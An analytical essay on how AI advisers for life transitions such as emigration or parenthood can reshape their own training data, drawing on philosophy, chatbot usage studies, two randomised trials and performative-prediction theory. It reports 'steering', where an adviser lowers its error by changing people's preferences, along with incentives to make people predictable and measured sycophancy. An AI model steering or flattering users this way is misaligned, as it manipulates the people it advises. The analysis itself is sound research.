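# Feedback loops when AI advice about life transitions shapes who undergoes them

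## How AI advice about a life transition can change the evidence it rests on

When people act on an AI system's advice about a major life change, they can alter the evidence used to train its next version. Such a system can predict how someone would rate life after having a child, starting a new career or moving abroad, using reports from people who have already done it. People who make the change after a hopeful prediction later add their own reports, while those put off by a gloomy one add none. A developer who retrains the system on the updated reports is training it partly on the effects of its earlier advice.

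Researchers have mostly studied this kind of feedback loop in systems that rank posts, recommend products and route drivers, where a poor suggestion usually does little harm. A *life transition* is a major change that is hard to reverse and may change a person's priorities. An *adviser* is any AI system that makes predictions or recommendations about such a decision, whether a general chatbot or a dedicated recommender.

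### Once round the loop

In a hypothetical case, Ana, a 34-year-old nurse in Porto, has an offer from a hospital in Toronto and asks an AI adviser whether to go. The adviser has learned from a few thousand nurses who emigrated and rated their lives from 0 to 10 three years later. Nurses who resemble Ana averaged 7, so the adviser predicts about 7 for her. It adds that most of them came to care more about their work and less about living near their families. People's *post-experience values* are what they care about after a transition and how they rate their lives then.

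Ana had been leaning towards staying, but she moves because of the 7. Her move raises the *uptake*, the share of people considering a transition who go through with it.

Ana arrives in Toronto remembering the adviser's prediction of 7. It may help her stay through a lonely first winter, which she treats as a phase because people like her apparently end up content. Or she may compare a perfectly ordinary life with the predicted 7 and feel cheated. Three years later she gives a rating in a survey, and the developer records it as coming from one more nurse who moved. The record doesn't show that she went because of the adviser, or what prediction she had read. During *retraining*, the developer fits the adviser again on data that people produced while its earlier version was in use, so Ana's rating influences the prediction for the next nurse in Porto.

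If the prediction had been 5, she would have stayed in Porto and there would be no report from Toronto. Reports that don't exist because advice steered people away are *missing outcomes*. Without them, the developer cannot tell whether the 5 was wrong.

The feedback loop occurs only if people act on the advice, their reports reach the training data, and the developer retrains the model. If any of these steps fails, the advice may still do good or harm, but its effects won't shape the model's later advice through this loop.

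A *performative prediction* is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Predicting a 7 for Ana may well change the rating she gives, whereas forecasting rain does not affect the weather. The *feedback coefficient*, b, is the number of points the reported outcome moves when the published prediction moves by one. If predicting 7 instead of 6 raises nurses' later ratings by 0.3 on average, b is 0.3. The *model-independent part*, s, consists of whatever does not respond to the prediction (wages, winters, Ana's temperament). After many rounds, an adviser may reach a *stable point*, a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it fits the data its own use produces. Even an adviser that fits this data well can give poor advice.

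### Why Ana cannot simply picture it

Ana could ignore the number and imagine Toronto for herself, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that imagining the outcome fails for some choices. In "Becoming a Vampire," the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a one-time offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, love it and would never go back, but they cannot explain it to a human. Paul adds that relying on them seems suspect because their preferences are now those of vampires.

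Paul applies the argument to having a first child in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). On the standard account of rational choice, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome of each option, weights it by how likely it is, and picks the option with the highest total. For most prospective parents, much of the value lies in what having this child will be like. But some knowledge comes only with the experience. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour and still learns something when she first sees red. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. If becoming a parent is one, prospective parents cannot assign even a rough value to what it will be like, so they cannot do the calculation. Cautious rules for deciding in ignorance do not help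 either, since nobody can pick the option with the least bad worst outcome without some idea of how bad the outcomes are.

Parenthood is usually also personally transformative, meaning that it changes a person's core preferences. Parents therefore judge the result by somewhat different preferences from the ones they had when they chose.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) argues that decision theory, like Newtonian physics, works for middle-sized cases but breaks down for the very small and the very large. In a small decision, such as taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf (Oxford University Press, 2021), the shopper just picks. A big decision is irrevocable and changes the person at the core. She makes it knowingly, and the option she rejected continues to trouble her. Marcus Arvan explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that someone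 whose values are about to change has no stable scale for comparing the options, so decision theory cannot show how a rational choice is possible.

Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. An AI adviser that learns from reports made after the birth collects his approval of the change, but not his earlier disapproval.

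Ullmann-Margalit also notes that marrying is rare in one person's life but common across a population, so an institution can treat big decisions as a class and design incentives that steer them. A widely used AI adviser would be in the same position. Ana makes her choice once, but the adviser would handle the same choice thousands of times, and a slight bias in its answers could produce a pattern of migration.

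The researcher Shahar Hechtlinger, in an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, groups moving abroad and a big career change with parenthood. But how much people can know about these transitions beforehand surely varies. A nurse who has already worked in two countries knows a good deal about what a third will be like, and Paul has conceded to a critic that people with close enough experience may already know what parenthood is like.

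### What other people's reports can supply

Reports from people who have made the change seem like the natural remedy, and experiments support using them. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked undergraduates to predict their reactions to a five-minute speed date (25 students) and to an evaluation by their peers (88 students). Students predicted more accurately when they knew only how another undergraduate had reacted than when they had information about the event itself, though they had expected the opposite. But a speed date is brief and doesn't change a person's values, so applying the result to emigration is a large extrapolation.

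Several philosophers have made a similar point against Paul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience but nobody can describe it. Looking still seems perfectly rational. Pettigrew extends the idea to changed preferences, proposing that we gather evidence on how people's preferences shift after a transition and weight each possible future self by its likelihood.

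According to Arvan, Paul accepts that statistics can make a transformative choice rational but objects that the choice is then no longer authentically one's own. In one of Paul's examples, Sally has always thought a child would make her happy but gives up the idea purely because childless people do better on average. Paul finds this bizarre, but plenty of people would call it prudent, and I don't expect an adviser's users to agree on this.

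Moss raises a problem that matters more to anyone building an adviser, which is that an overall rate can mislead people in a subgroup. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural say the same. Someone who might decline an epidural cannot assume that her own chance is 50%. Emigrants' experiences may also differ by some factor that no developer thought to record.

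Even complete records would not show whether a transition satisfied people's existing preferences or gave them new ones. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy imagine a randomised trial in which a vampire bites half the students, and every bitten student later reports a richer life and no wish to go back. The trial would produce the same data whether the bite had satisfied the students' preferences or replaced them. Ana's 7 likewise doesn't show whether Toronto suited the preferences she already had or changed them.

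So the adviser's prediction is narrower than Ana's question. It is the average rating, some years after moving, among people who share her recorded features, moved, and answered the survey. It does not describe what living in Toronto is like or compare it with the life she would have had in Porto.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, concludes that AI cannot make a transformative choice rational, because the data that would settle its value often do not exist. Villiger assumes ideal conditions for the AI, so better engineering would not help. Someone persuaded by the mystery box will think this conclusion too strong. The feedback problem arises whether or not Villiger is right. Even if other people's reports were excellent evidence when an AI adviser launched, they would change once people began to act on its advice.

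### Three effects of the advice

Advice can change who goes, what they come to value, and what happens to everyone else. Each needs its own test.

AI advice can change the average outcome among people who emigrate by changing who goes. Suppose 1,000 nurses are considering a move to Toronto, and 100 of them would go without any advice and later rate their lives at 7 on average. An AI adviser that encourages emigration persuades another 50, who were less keen for good reasons and who end up at 5.5. The average among movers falls to 6.5. Toronto is no worse, and the original 100 are doing just as well, but after retraining the adviser predicts a lower rating for all of them. An adviser that discourages emigration creates the reverse problem, because there is no data on how the people it dissuades would have fared abroad.

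People may not notice that AI advice is steering them. Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" only for facing a big decision and recognizing it as one, as distinct from drifting into it. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that people given a ranked list of paths can appear to opt while drifting towards the top one.

The effect on values is harder to detect. If Ana's confidence in the 7 helps her through the first winter and she ends up at 7, the adviser has made a *self-fulfilling prediction*, which comes true partly because it was made. If the 7 sets her up for disappointment and she ends up at 5, it was a *self-defeating prediction*, which turns out false partly because people acted on it. More troublingly, an adviser could lower its prediction error by changing people instead of learning about them, which is called *steering*. Villiger, following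 an argument by Sharadin, points out that a film recommender can become more accurate by learning a viewer's taste or by showing the same kind of film until the viewer likes it. Steering can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards low error does so however the error was lowered. That this happens with life transitions is still an inference from other fields, but an adviser that Ana consults every week of her first year abroad would have far more opportunity to shape her than one that answers a single question.

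The advice also affects people who didn't receive it. Ana's old ward is short of a nurse, her parents see her twice a year, and if enough nurses follow the same advice, rents near the Toronto hospital go up. Some of those people also fill in surveys, so a developer who treats them as an unaffected comparison group will make errors. Across a population, the result may be *homogenization*, a fall in the variety of paths people take. Crowding can also make a path worse for those who take it. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic simulation in which navigation services could lengthen journeys once the share of drivers using them passed a threshold. Ji gives the example of a student who picks computer science when AI makes the degree look valuable, just as AI automates the simpler programming work. There the technology changes the path, rather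 than the advice, but the student also faces a future that shifts after the choice.

The effects can also cancel out. If less enthusiastic movers lower the average as much as self-fulfilling optimism raises it, the developer sees a steady 7 and concludes that nothing has changed.

### Which parts exist today

People already consult chatbots about decisions this big; Villiger's examples include whether to leave a partner. A general chatbot usually relies on what people have written about emigrating, not on a table of emigrants' ratings. This is a looser form of the same evidence, with no record of who wrote and who didn't.

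Career recommenders are closer to the adviser in Ana's case. *STEP* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that ranks the occupations a person might move to next, based on their past jobs, the time between them and, where available, their level of education. One of its main data sources is a set of 361,207 pseudonymised résumés from the Flemish public employment service, covering 1.67 million work experiences. A language model matched the jobs in these résumés to a standard European list of 3,007 occupations. A prediction scores well when the job the person actually took next ranks high.

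That target records what people did, not how they rated it afterwards, so STEP learns about uptake and nothing about post-experience values. It would rank a job that thousands take and regret as high as one that thousands take and love. The target also omits people's motives. *On Reasoning Behind Next Occupation Recommendation* (Dong, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), which uses résumés of US white-collar workers, notes that real data rarely capture why people chose their next occupation. It used a language model to write plausible reasons and trained smaller models on them. If an earlier recommendation had prompted some of the moves, neither the résumé nor the generated reason would probably reveal it.

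Some evidence suggests that advice affects careers. Johary and colleagues cite randomised trials in public employment services in which pointing job seekers towards suitable alternative occupations improved their labour market results. Those trials based their suggestions on general patterns of movement between occupations, or on similarity of skills, rather than on a model of each person's history. If an employment service adopted a recommender like STEP and later retrained it on its clients' new résumés, this would complete the feedback loop for careers, at least in terms of which moves people make.

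No study has yet observed the whole loop for a life transition. The evidence is thin even for online platforms, where each cycle is quick. Pedreschi and colleagues found that the available data typically record users' choices but not the recommendations that came before them, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. They call for data that follow people over time and record the recommendations, reactions and retraining in every cycle. For emigration, this would mean keeping Ana's original prediction until her survey came back. With three years between advice and report, two cycles take six years, and few AI models stay in service that long.

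## Measuring whether the advice changes what people do

To judge how much the feedback loop matters, an auditor needs to know how many people facing a decision consult an adviser, and how many of those decide differently as a result. If every nurse who consulted an adviser about emigrating then did what she had already planned, the adviser's next training set would contain the same movers as if nobody had asked. The advice could then affect the data only through the movers' later ratings. Usage data give a rough idea of how many people ask. The closest evidence on how many decide differently comes from two randomised trials of chatbots, but both ended long before anyone could have emigrated or had a child.

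### How many people ask

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automatic classifier found 37,657 conversations, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives, not counting requests for facts or general opinions. Health and wellness made up 27% of these 37,657 conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest concerned subjects such as parenting, legal trouble and spirituality.

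By these figures, roughly 9,800 conversations were about careers, but nobody knows how many concerned a life transition. The career category covers both asking for a pay rise and leaving nursing for good. Emigration has no category of its own, and a question about whether to have a child could plausibly fall under relationships, health or parenting. An auditor interested in one transition would have to reclassify the conversations.

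The best-known figure for the share of ChatGPT chats that seek life advice comes from a leaked internal OpenAI document. Kashmir Hill reported in "A.I. Is His Wingman" (*The New York Times*, 29 November 2026) that the document put the share at about 15%, with nearly half of those chats about relationships and other interpersonal problems. According to Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, an employee gave the newspaper the document, and OpenAI has not published the figure. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) repeats both numbers from the same document, so it isn't a second measurement. OpenAI staff also warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could give definite answers to questions that have no reliable answer, such as "Will he love me again?" A rating of 7 for a life in Toronto, given without a range,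 has much the same fault.

OpenAI publishes some usage data, using a language model to classify a million consumer messages a month, all from adults. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reports that "practical guidance" rose from 26.1% of requests in July 2024 to 28.1% in September 2026, but that category includes tutoring and how-to questions. The sample leaves out people who have refused to let OpenAI train on their data. This exclusion suits a study of the feedback loop, because those people's chats could not reach the training data anyway. The sample also leaves out company accounts (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026).

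The 6%, 15% and 28% figures measure different quantities. They come from different products and use different definitions, and one is a share of conversations while another is a share of messages. All three describe what people type into a chatbot, but the feedback loop depends on the share of people facing a decision who consult one. A survey mentioned in Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* comes closer to measuring that, suggesting that one in three US adults has used a chatbot for help with a career decision.

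Reliance also seems to be growing. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oracle" as a chatbot that people treat as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. It counts prompts that ask the chatbot to decide ("should I quit?") as oracle use, but not prompts that ask for options to weigh. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace, oracle use rose between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. Trends were similar in 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their own histories. The method probably misses some oracle use because it counts only explicit requests. The 52 volunteers are also a small group and may not be typical.

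The donors also underestimated how often they used chatbots as oracles, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis. An operator who asks emigrants whether AI influenced them should therefore expect them to underreport it. In a longer study, the team analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people and found that models biased towards a particular perspective led to more oracle use. If that holds for life transitions, the share of people who consult an adviser depends partly on how the adviser answers, and an opinionated one will draw more questions like "should I go?"

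Anthropic notes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of cases, people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The classifier found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised too much, in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Agreeing with what someone already wants to do may make them more committed to the plan without changing it. To find out how advice affects decisions, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others.

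### What people reported two to three weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran such a trial with 2,302 UK residents, recruited online to represent the population (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each participant chose to answer questions about health, careers or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (the May 2024 version). In eight groups, participants discussed their chosen subject. These groups differed in how strongly the prompt stressed safety, whether it called for concrete or general advice, and whether the model had access to the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The ninth, a control group, talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and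 reported whether they had followed the advice.

Of the people who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the controls. The controls had discussed hobbies with a chatbot and also received advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The gap is 16 points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model) from 10 to 22.

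The 75.6% may include people who would have done the same thing without the chatbot, so it isn't the share whose behaviour the chatbot changed. If a colleague of Ana's has already signed with the Toronto hospital when a chatbot tells her to go, she follows the advice, but uptake is the same as it would have been without it. The 16-point gap doesn't isolate changed decisions either, because both groups received advice, on different subjects. A group that thought about its personal problem without a chatbot would have been a closer comparison for this purpose, but the trial had none. People followed advice more often when it had surprised them, which is a small hint that some did more than carry out existing plans. But the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, so the link may have another cause.

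The result on personalisation is cleaner. Everyone in that comparison discussed a personal matter with the same model, but it could see personal details only for a randomly chosen group. In that group 77.7% reported following the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others, and the interval for the difference was 0.2 to 8 points. The effect is small and might be close to zero. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that it could be larger in everyday use, where a chatbot may remember dozens or hundreds of earlier conversations. That is plausible for an adviser that Ana has used for years, but the study did not test it.

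People were not clearly less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. A language model rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggested action was, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. They found no reliable relation between this score and whether people followed the advice, and people followed more than 60% of the advice rated high or very high. Participants were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems, but even for the most severe, 62% reported following it. Career advice had the lowest rate of following, at 64.8%, compared with 73.0% for health and 70.5% for relationships.

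This is worrying for anyone building an adviser for hard-to-reverse decisions, but the evidence is weakest for the decisions with the highest stakes. The researchers note that most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues. Very few people were in the top band for stakes, and the published chart omits seven of them because their groups were too small to plot. A suggestion can also be rated high-stakes while being far less consequential than emigrating. So the trial gives some reason to doubt that people become more careful as stakes rise, but almost no information about how they treat advice on whether to have a child.

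Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and life satisfaction into one score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, but two to three weeks later the difference had gone. People who followed their advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true in the hobby group, perhaps because people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better anyway. At follow-up, people given personalised advice were a little better off than people given advice without their details, but no better off than the hobby group.

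The fact that many people follow an AI's advice about life transitions is not enough evidence that the advice helps them. An operator could see three-quarters of users following the advice and conclude that it was helping, even if a chat about gardening would have done as much for their well-being.

### Talking to an older version of oneself

The decisions in a trial led from the MIT Media Lab were much closer to life transitions. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28 and asked each for an important decision they expected to face in the next year, framed as a choice between two options. Education accounted for 37% of the decisions, careers for 26% and moving for 17%. Only six people, about 3%, brought a decision about relationships or family.

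Participants said which of two options, A or B, they were leaning towards, described their hopes for the next 30 years, and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. The system aged the photograph, cloned the voice and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write memories for an older self who had taken a particular option. Participants then talked to this avatar for seven to ten minutes. One group met an older self who had chosen A, another met one who had chosen B, and a third met both. A fourth group met both and an older self who had chosen C, a new option the system invented from the person's stated goals. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. The 37 controls thought their decision over as they normally would. Afterwards, everyone stated their choice again.

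| Avatars | People | Outcome | Avatar group | Controls | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | 39 | moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | 38 | moved either way | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A and B | 38 | moved to B | 13.2% | 2.7% | 0.061 |
| A, B and C | 40 | chose C | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the avatars made no difference, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Three of the five p-values are 0.05 or higher, including both for a single avatar. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these three results marginally significant and treat them as preliminary evidence.

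The evidence may be weaker than the reported p-values suggest. In the A-only group, 18.4% of 38 people is 7, and 8.1% of the 37 controls is 3. For those counts, a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which considers only gaps in the expected direction, gives a p-value of about 0.17, not 0.068. The B-only result comes out at about 0.15 instead of 0.054. The researchers used Fisher's exact test but may have compared something other than the raw counts, and they report the controls' rate of moving to B as 5.3% in one comparison and 2.7% in another. The p-values for the two stronger results do match the counts, but only if the test is one-sided. A two-sided test gives about 0.03 for each, which still meets the convention.

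The trial gives reasonable evidence that meeting several avatars shifted people's stated choices, but only a hint that meeting one avatar pulled people towards its path. A regression on whether people changed their decision is consistent with this. All four avatar groups changed more often than the controls, with p-values from 0.013 to 0.052. The groups were small, and with about 38 people in each and a control rate near 10%, a trial will usually fail to detect a difference much smaller than 26 percentage points.

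About a third of the balanced group switched, but in both directions. Movement towards A rose by about 13 points over the controls, and movement towards B by 10.5. If A were "go to Toronto" and B "stay in Porto", total uptake would barely change although many people had changed their minds. An operator who tracked only the total would miss that a different set of people had gone, and that their ratings three years later might differ too.

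The avatars also described only good outcomes. According to Science News, the team avoided bad ones because imagining a negative future can increase distress. So even the balanced group met two contented older selves, whereas an adviser might warn Ana about the first winter.

### Why neither trial measures a life transition

The MIT researchers last measured people's stated choices at the end of a 30- to 40-minute session. People who had changed their choice also reported weaker intentions to follow through than those who had not, so some of the changes may not have lasted. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, told Science News that it remains to be seen whether people stick with their new choice. The UK trial did follow up, but only two or three weeks later, and it asked whether people had followed any piece of advice.

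Neither trial recorded a birth, a resignation or a move abroad. Between saying she will go to Toronto and arriving there, Ana has to get her qualifications recognised, obtain a visa and perhaps persuade a partner, and the effect of a single conversation could wear off at any of these steps. It could also grow if she keeps going back to the adviser and hears the same encouragement. We can't determine from existing data which is more common. Both trials also studied paid panel members in a single session, and people who seek out an adviser while making a real decision may be more open to advice or already more settled on a choice.

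The comparison group is also a problem. The decision scientist Simon van Baal told Science News that he wished the MIT controls had talked to another person instead of thinking alone, since people normally talk to someone. If a frank friend would have changed as many minds as the avatars did, the effect comes from conversation in general. Using AI instead of a friend would still matter for the feedback loop, because one widely used adviser would be replacing many different friends.

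The employment-service trials that Johary and colleagues cite measured real outcomes, but they did not test a chatbot, and changing jobs is usually easier to undo than having a child. An operator that wants to know how its own adviser affects a transition will have to measure the effect.

### Giving access at random

Suppose 1,000 nurses are considering a move and 200 of them would go if no adviser existed, so uptake is 20%. If 30% consult the adviser and it changes the decision of 10% of those in one direction, from staying to going, then:

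change in uptake = 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

Uptake rises from 20% to 23%, so 30 of the 230 nurses who now move do so because of the adviser. If all 230 later report their ratings, 13% of the reports on emigration will come from those 30. Uptake rises less if the adviser influences people in both directions. If it changes the same number of minds, but sends 6% of its users abroad and persuades 4% to stay, uptake rises by only 0.30 × 0.02, or 0.6 of a percentage point.

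The 30% is fairly easy to estimate from a survey of people considering a move, or better, from usage logs. The 10% is harder. Comparing nurses who consulted the adviser with nurses who did not would be misleading, because people who ask about emigrating are probably keener on it to begin with. An operator can avoid this problem by finding people who are considering the transition, offering the adviser to a randomly chosen half, and recording what everyone has done some years later. The two halves start out alike on average, so a difference in uptake beyond what chance would produce comes from the offer.

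Not everyone will comply with their assignment. Suppose that half of the nurses offered the adviser use it, while 20% of the others use a similar chatbot elsewhere. Three years later, 23% of the nurses who received the offer have emigrated, compared with 20% of the others. The offer raised use by 30 percentage points and emigration by 3, so using an adviser raised emigration by 3/30, or 10 percentage points, among the nurses who used one because of the offer. This calculation is valid only if the offer affects decisions just by getting people to use an adviser, doesn't put anyone off using one, and the other chatbot has about the same effect. It also assumes that one nurse's access doesn't affect another's decision, which is doubtful if they work on the same ward.

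Before the lottery, the operator should record how strongly each person leans towards going. It can then compare uptake between the two halves separately for those who lean towards staying and those who lean towards going, and spot opposite effects that cancel out in the total, like those in the balanced MIT group. It should also record the version of the adviser and the prediction it showed. The outcome should come from a source more reliable than memory, such as a professional register or an employment contract, with the person's consent. Emigrants are hard to reach, and if the operator loses track of more people in one half than in the other, the halves are no longer balanced as the lottery made them.

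A trial needs about 2,900 people in each group, all followed to the end, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 23% in the share who make a transition, at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a rise of one percentage point takes about 25,000 per group. A national employment service could find that many people considering a career change, but a small company that advises on emigration could not. It would have to settle for detecting only large effects or pool its data with others.

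Withholding the adviser may also seem unfair. When a new service has room for only some applicants, a lottery is arguably the fairest way to choose them. A waiting list, which eventually gives everyone access, works better for people considering a career change than for Ana, whose job offer expires. The operator of a general chatbot cannot realistically bar people from asking about Toronto. It could instead randomly vary one feature, such as whether the answer includes a predicted rating. This would show the effect of that feature but not of the whole adviser.

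Anthropic proposes a lighter approach of interviewing people some time after Claude has given them guidance. Unlike transcripts, interviews would show what people went on to do. Without a comparison group, though, they would rely on people's own accounts of what swayed them, and the donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues misjudged even how often they asked.

A trial of an emigration adviser takes years, so the operator could also record earlier signs, such as a visa application within six months, to get a provisional answer in time to act on it. But some applicants never leave, so the operator would have to keep following both groups until it knew who had moved.

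## Modelling what happens when the adviser is retrained on its own effects

A trial of access measures how one version of an adviser affects its users. To predict what the adviser will be like after several rounds of retraining, a developer also needs to know how a prediction changes what people report and how those reports change each new version. Economists worked out the simplest case in 1954, when they asked whether a forecast can still come true once people have read it.

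### Whether a published forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and reach, and their reactions would change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, using election forecasts, both offered formal replies in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in their survey *Performative Prediction* that both replies reached the same result. Some public prediction will come true as long as the outcome responds continuously to it, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

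The proof can be drawn as a square with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 10. The two are equal along the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, and where it does, the prediction equals the outcome it causes.

Suppose nurses who read a prediction of 5 for life in Toronto later report 6 on average, and nurses who read 8 report 7.2. The first prediction was too low and the second too high. If the average report changes continuously with the prediction, some prediction between 5 and 8 would match the average report of the nurses who read it.

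The theorem does not help a developer find that number. There may also be several such numbers, some much better for the nurses than others. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in a model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Emigration isn't a market of that kind, but an adviser draws on many kinds of data, so a developer shouldn't assume that a correct prediction always exists.

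### From one forecast to a retrained model

An adviser makes a different prediction for each person, and a developer improves it by trial. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to this case. Its main device is the *distribution map*, which assigns to each possible model the data that people would produce if that model were in use. An optimistic adviser, for example, would produce a different set of movers and ratings than a gloomy one. The developer doesn't know the map and sees only the data from the version in use.

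A *loss* measures how bad a prediction is. With squared error, for example, predicting 8 for someone who reports 6 costs 4. In each round of retraining, the developer finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the current version produced, and then puts that model into use. Writing θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data it produces:

next θ = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

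At a stable point, retraining leaves θ unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the developer never finds a reason to change such a model in the data it produces. An *optimal point* is the model with the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data its own use produces. It is harder to find, since the data from one model do not show how another would have done.

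Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal predictions with a biased coin, which can represent whether a nurse is still abroad after three years. Suppose 70% of nurses are still abroad when the adviser predicts 50%, and this share rises by one percentage point for every ten points the adviser adds to its prediction. The stable prediction is 72.2%, and 72.2% of the nurses then stay. The optimal prediction is 75%, although only 72.5% then stay. The optimal prediction has a slightly lower average squared error because the exaggeration moves the outcome a little closer to certainty. This creates an incentive to make people predictable, which matters when a developer chooses the adviser's aim.

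Retraining reaches a stable point if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues state the condition with three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings move by one unit. The researchers measure the shift by treating each data set as a pile of earth and finding the least work that would reshape one pile into the other.
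- *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from their best values. If the loss is a bowl, a large γ means steep sides that hold the best settings in place.
- *Smoothness*, β, is the most that the slope of the bowl can change when a data point moves by one unit. If β is large, a small change in people's reports can shift the best settings a long way.

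If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining shrinks the distance to it by a factor of εβ/γ or smaller. For an adviser that publishes a single number and is trained on squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. This means that moving the prediction by one point must move the reports by less than one point.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any part of the condition is missing. In their simplest example of failure, the outcome changes abruptly as the forecast changes. For example, an adviser might forecast how crowded a career path will be, from 0 to 1. If the forecast is at least a half, everyone avoids the path and it ends up empty. If the forecast is lower, everyone chooses it. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no forecast comes true.

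### Describing the loop with two numbers

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a simpler description of how people respond:

average reported outcome = s + b × prediction

Here b is the feedback coefficient, which Hardt writes as β; the change avoids confusion with the symbol for smoothness. A developer with plenty of data who minimises squared error will set each new prediction to the average report from the last round, so the next prediction is s + b × the current one.

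If s = 4 and b = 0.4 on a ten-point scale, and the first version predicts 8, the nurses who read it report 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.2 on average, so the second version predicts 7.2. The third predicts 6.88 and the fourth 6.75. The predictions settle at s/(1 − b) = 4/0.6, or 6.67, and each round leaves 40% of the gap. The 4 is the average report that would follow a prediction of 0. It isn't a forecast of how nurses would fare without an adviser, since they would still have their own expectations.

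If predictions are self-defeating, b is negative and retraining overshoots. With s = 9 and b = −0.5, a first prediction of 8 is followed by 5, 6.5 and 5.75, and the predictions converge on 6. Nurses who ask in one round would get a much gloomier answer than those who ask in the next, even though Toronto hasn't changed.

Hardt shows that three successive versions are enough to recover both numbers:

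b = (third − second) / (second − first) = (6.88 − 7.2) / (7.2 − 8) = 0.4

s = second − b × first = 7.2 − 0.4 × 8 = 4

The developer can then go straight to 6.67 without waiting for retraining to reach it. But this only works if the prediction changes between rounds. If an adviser starts at its stable point, its prediction never changes, so its history contains no information about b.

The calculation also treats each average as exact. Suppose nurses' ratings typically differ from the average by 2 points and 400 nurses report in each round, so each average is typically off by about 0.1. If the second version comes out 0.1 too high and the third 0.1 too low, the versions are 8, 7.3 and 6.82, which gives estimates of 0.69 for b and 5.8 for the stable point. With both errors reversed, the estimates are 0.18 and 6.9. A larger change between the first two versions would make the estimate of b more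 precise, but the developer could guarantee one only by publishing a prediction it believed to be wrong.

### When the first error decides the outcome

Now suppose nurses rate the change in their lives from −5 to 5, with s = 0.2 and b = 1.2. A one-point rise in the prediction raises the average report by more than a point. Two advisers that differ only in their first prediction end up at opposite ends of the scale.

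| Version | First prediction 1 | First prediction −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 1.88 | −2.44 |
| 4 | 2.46 | −2.73 |
| 6 | 3.98 | −3.49 |
| 8 | 5 | −4.58 |
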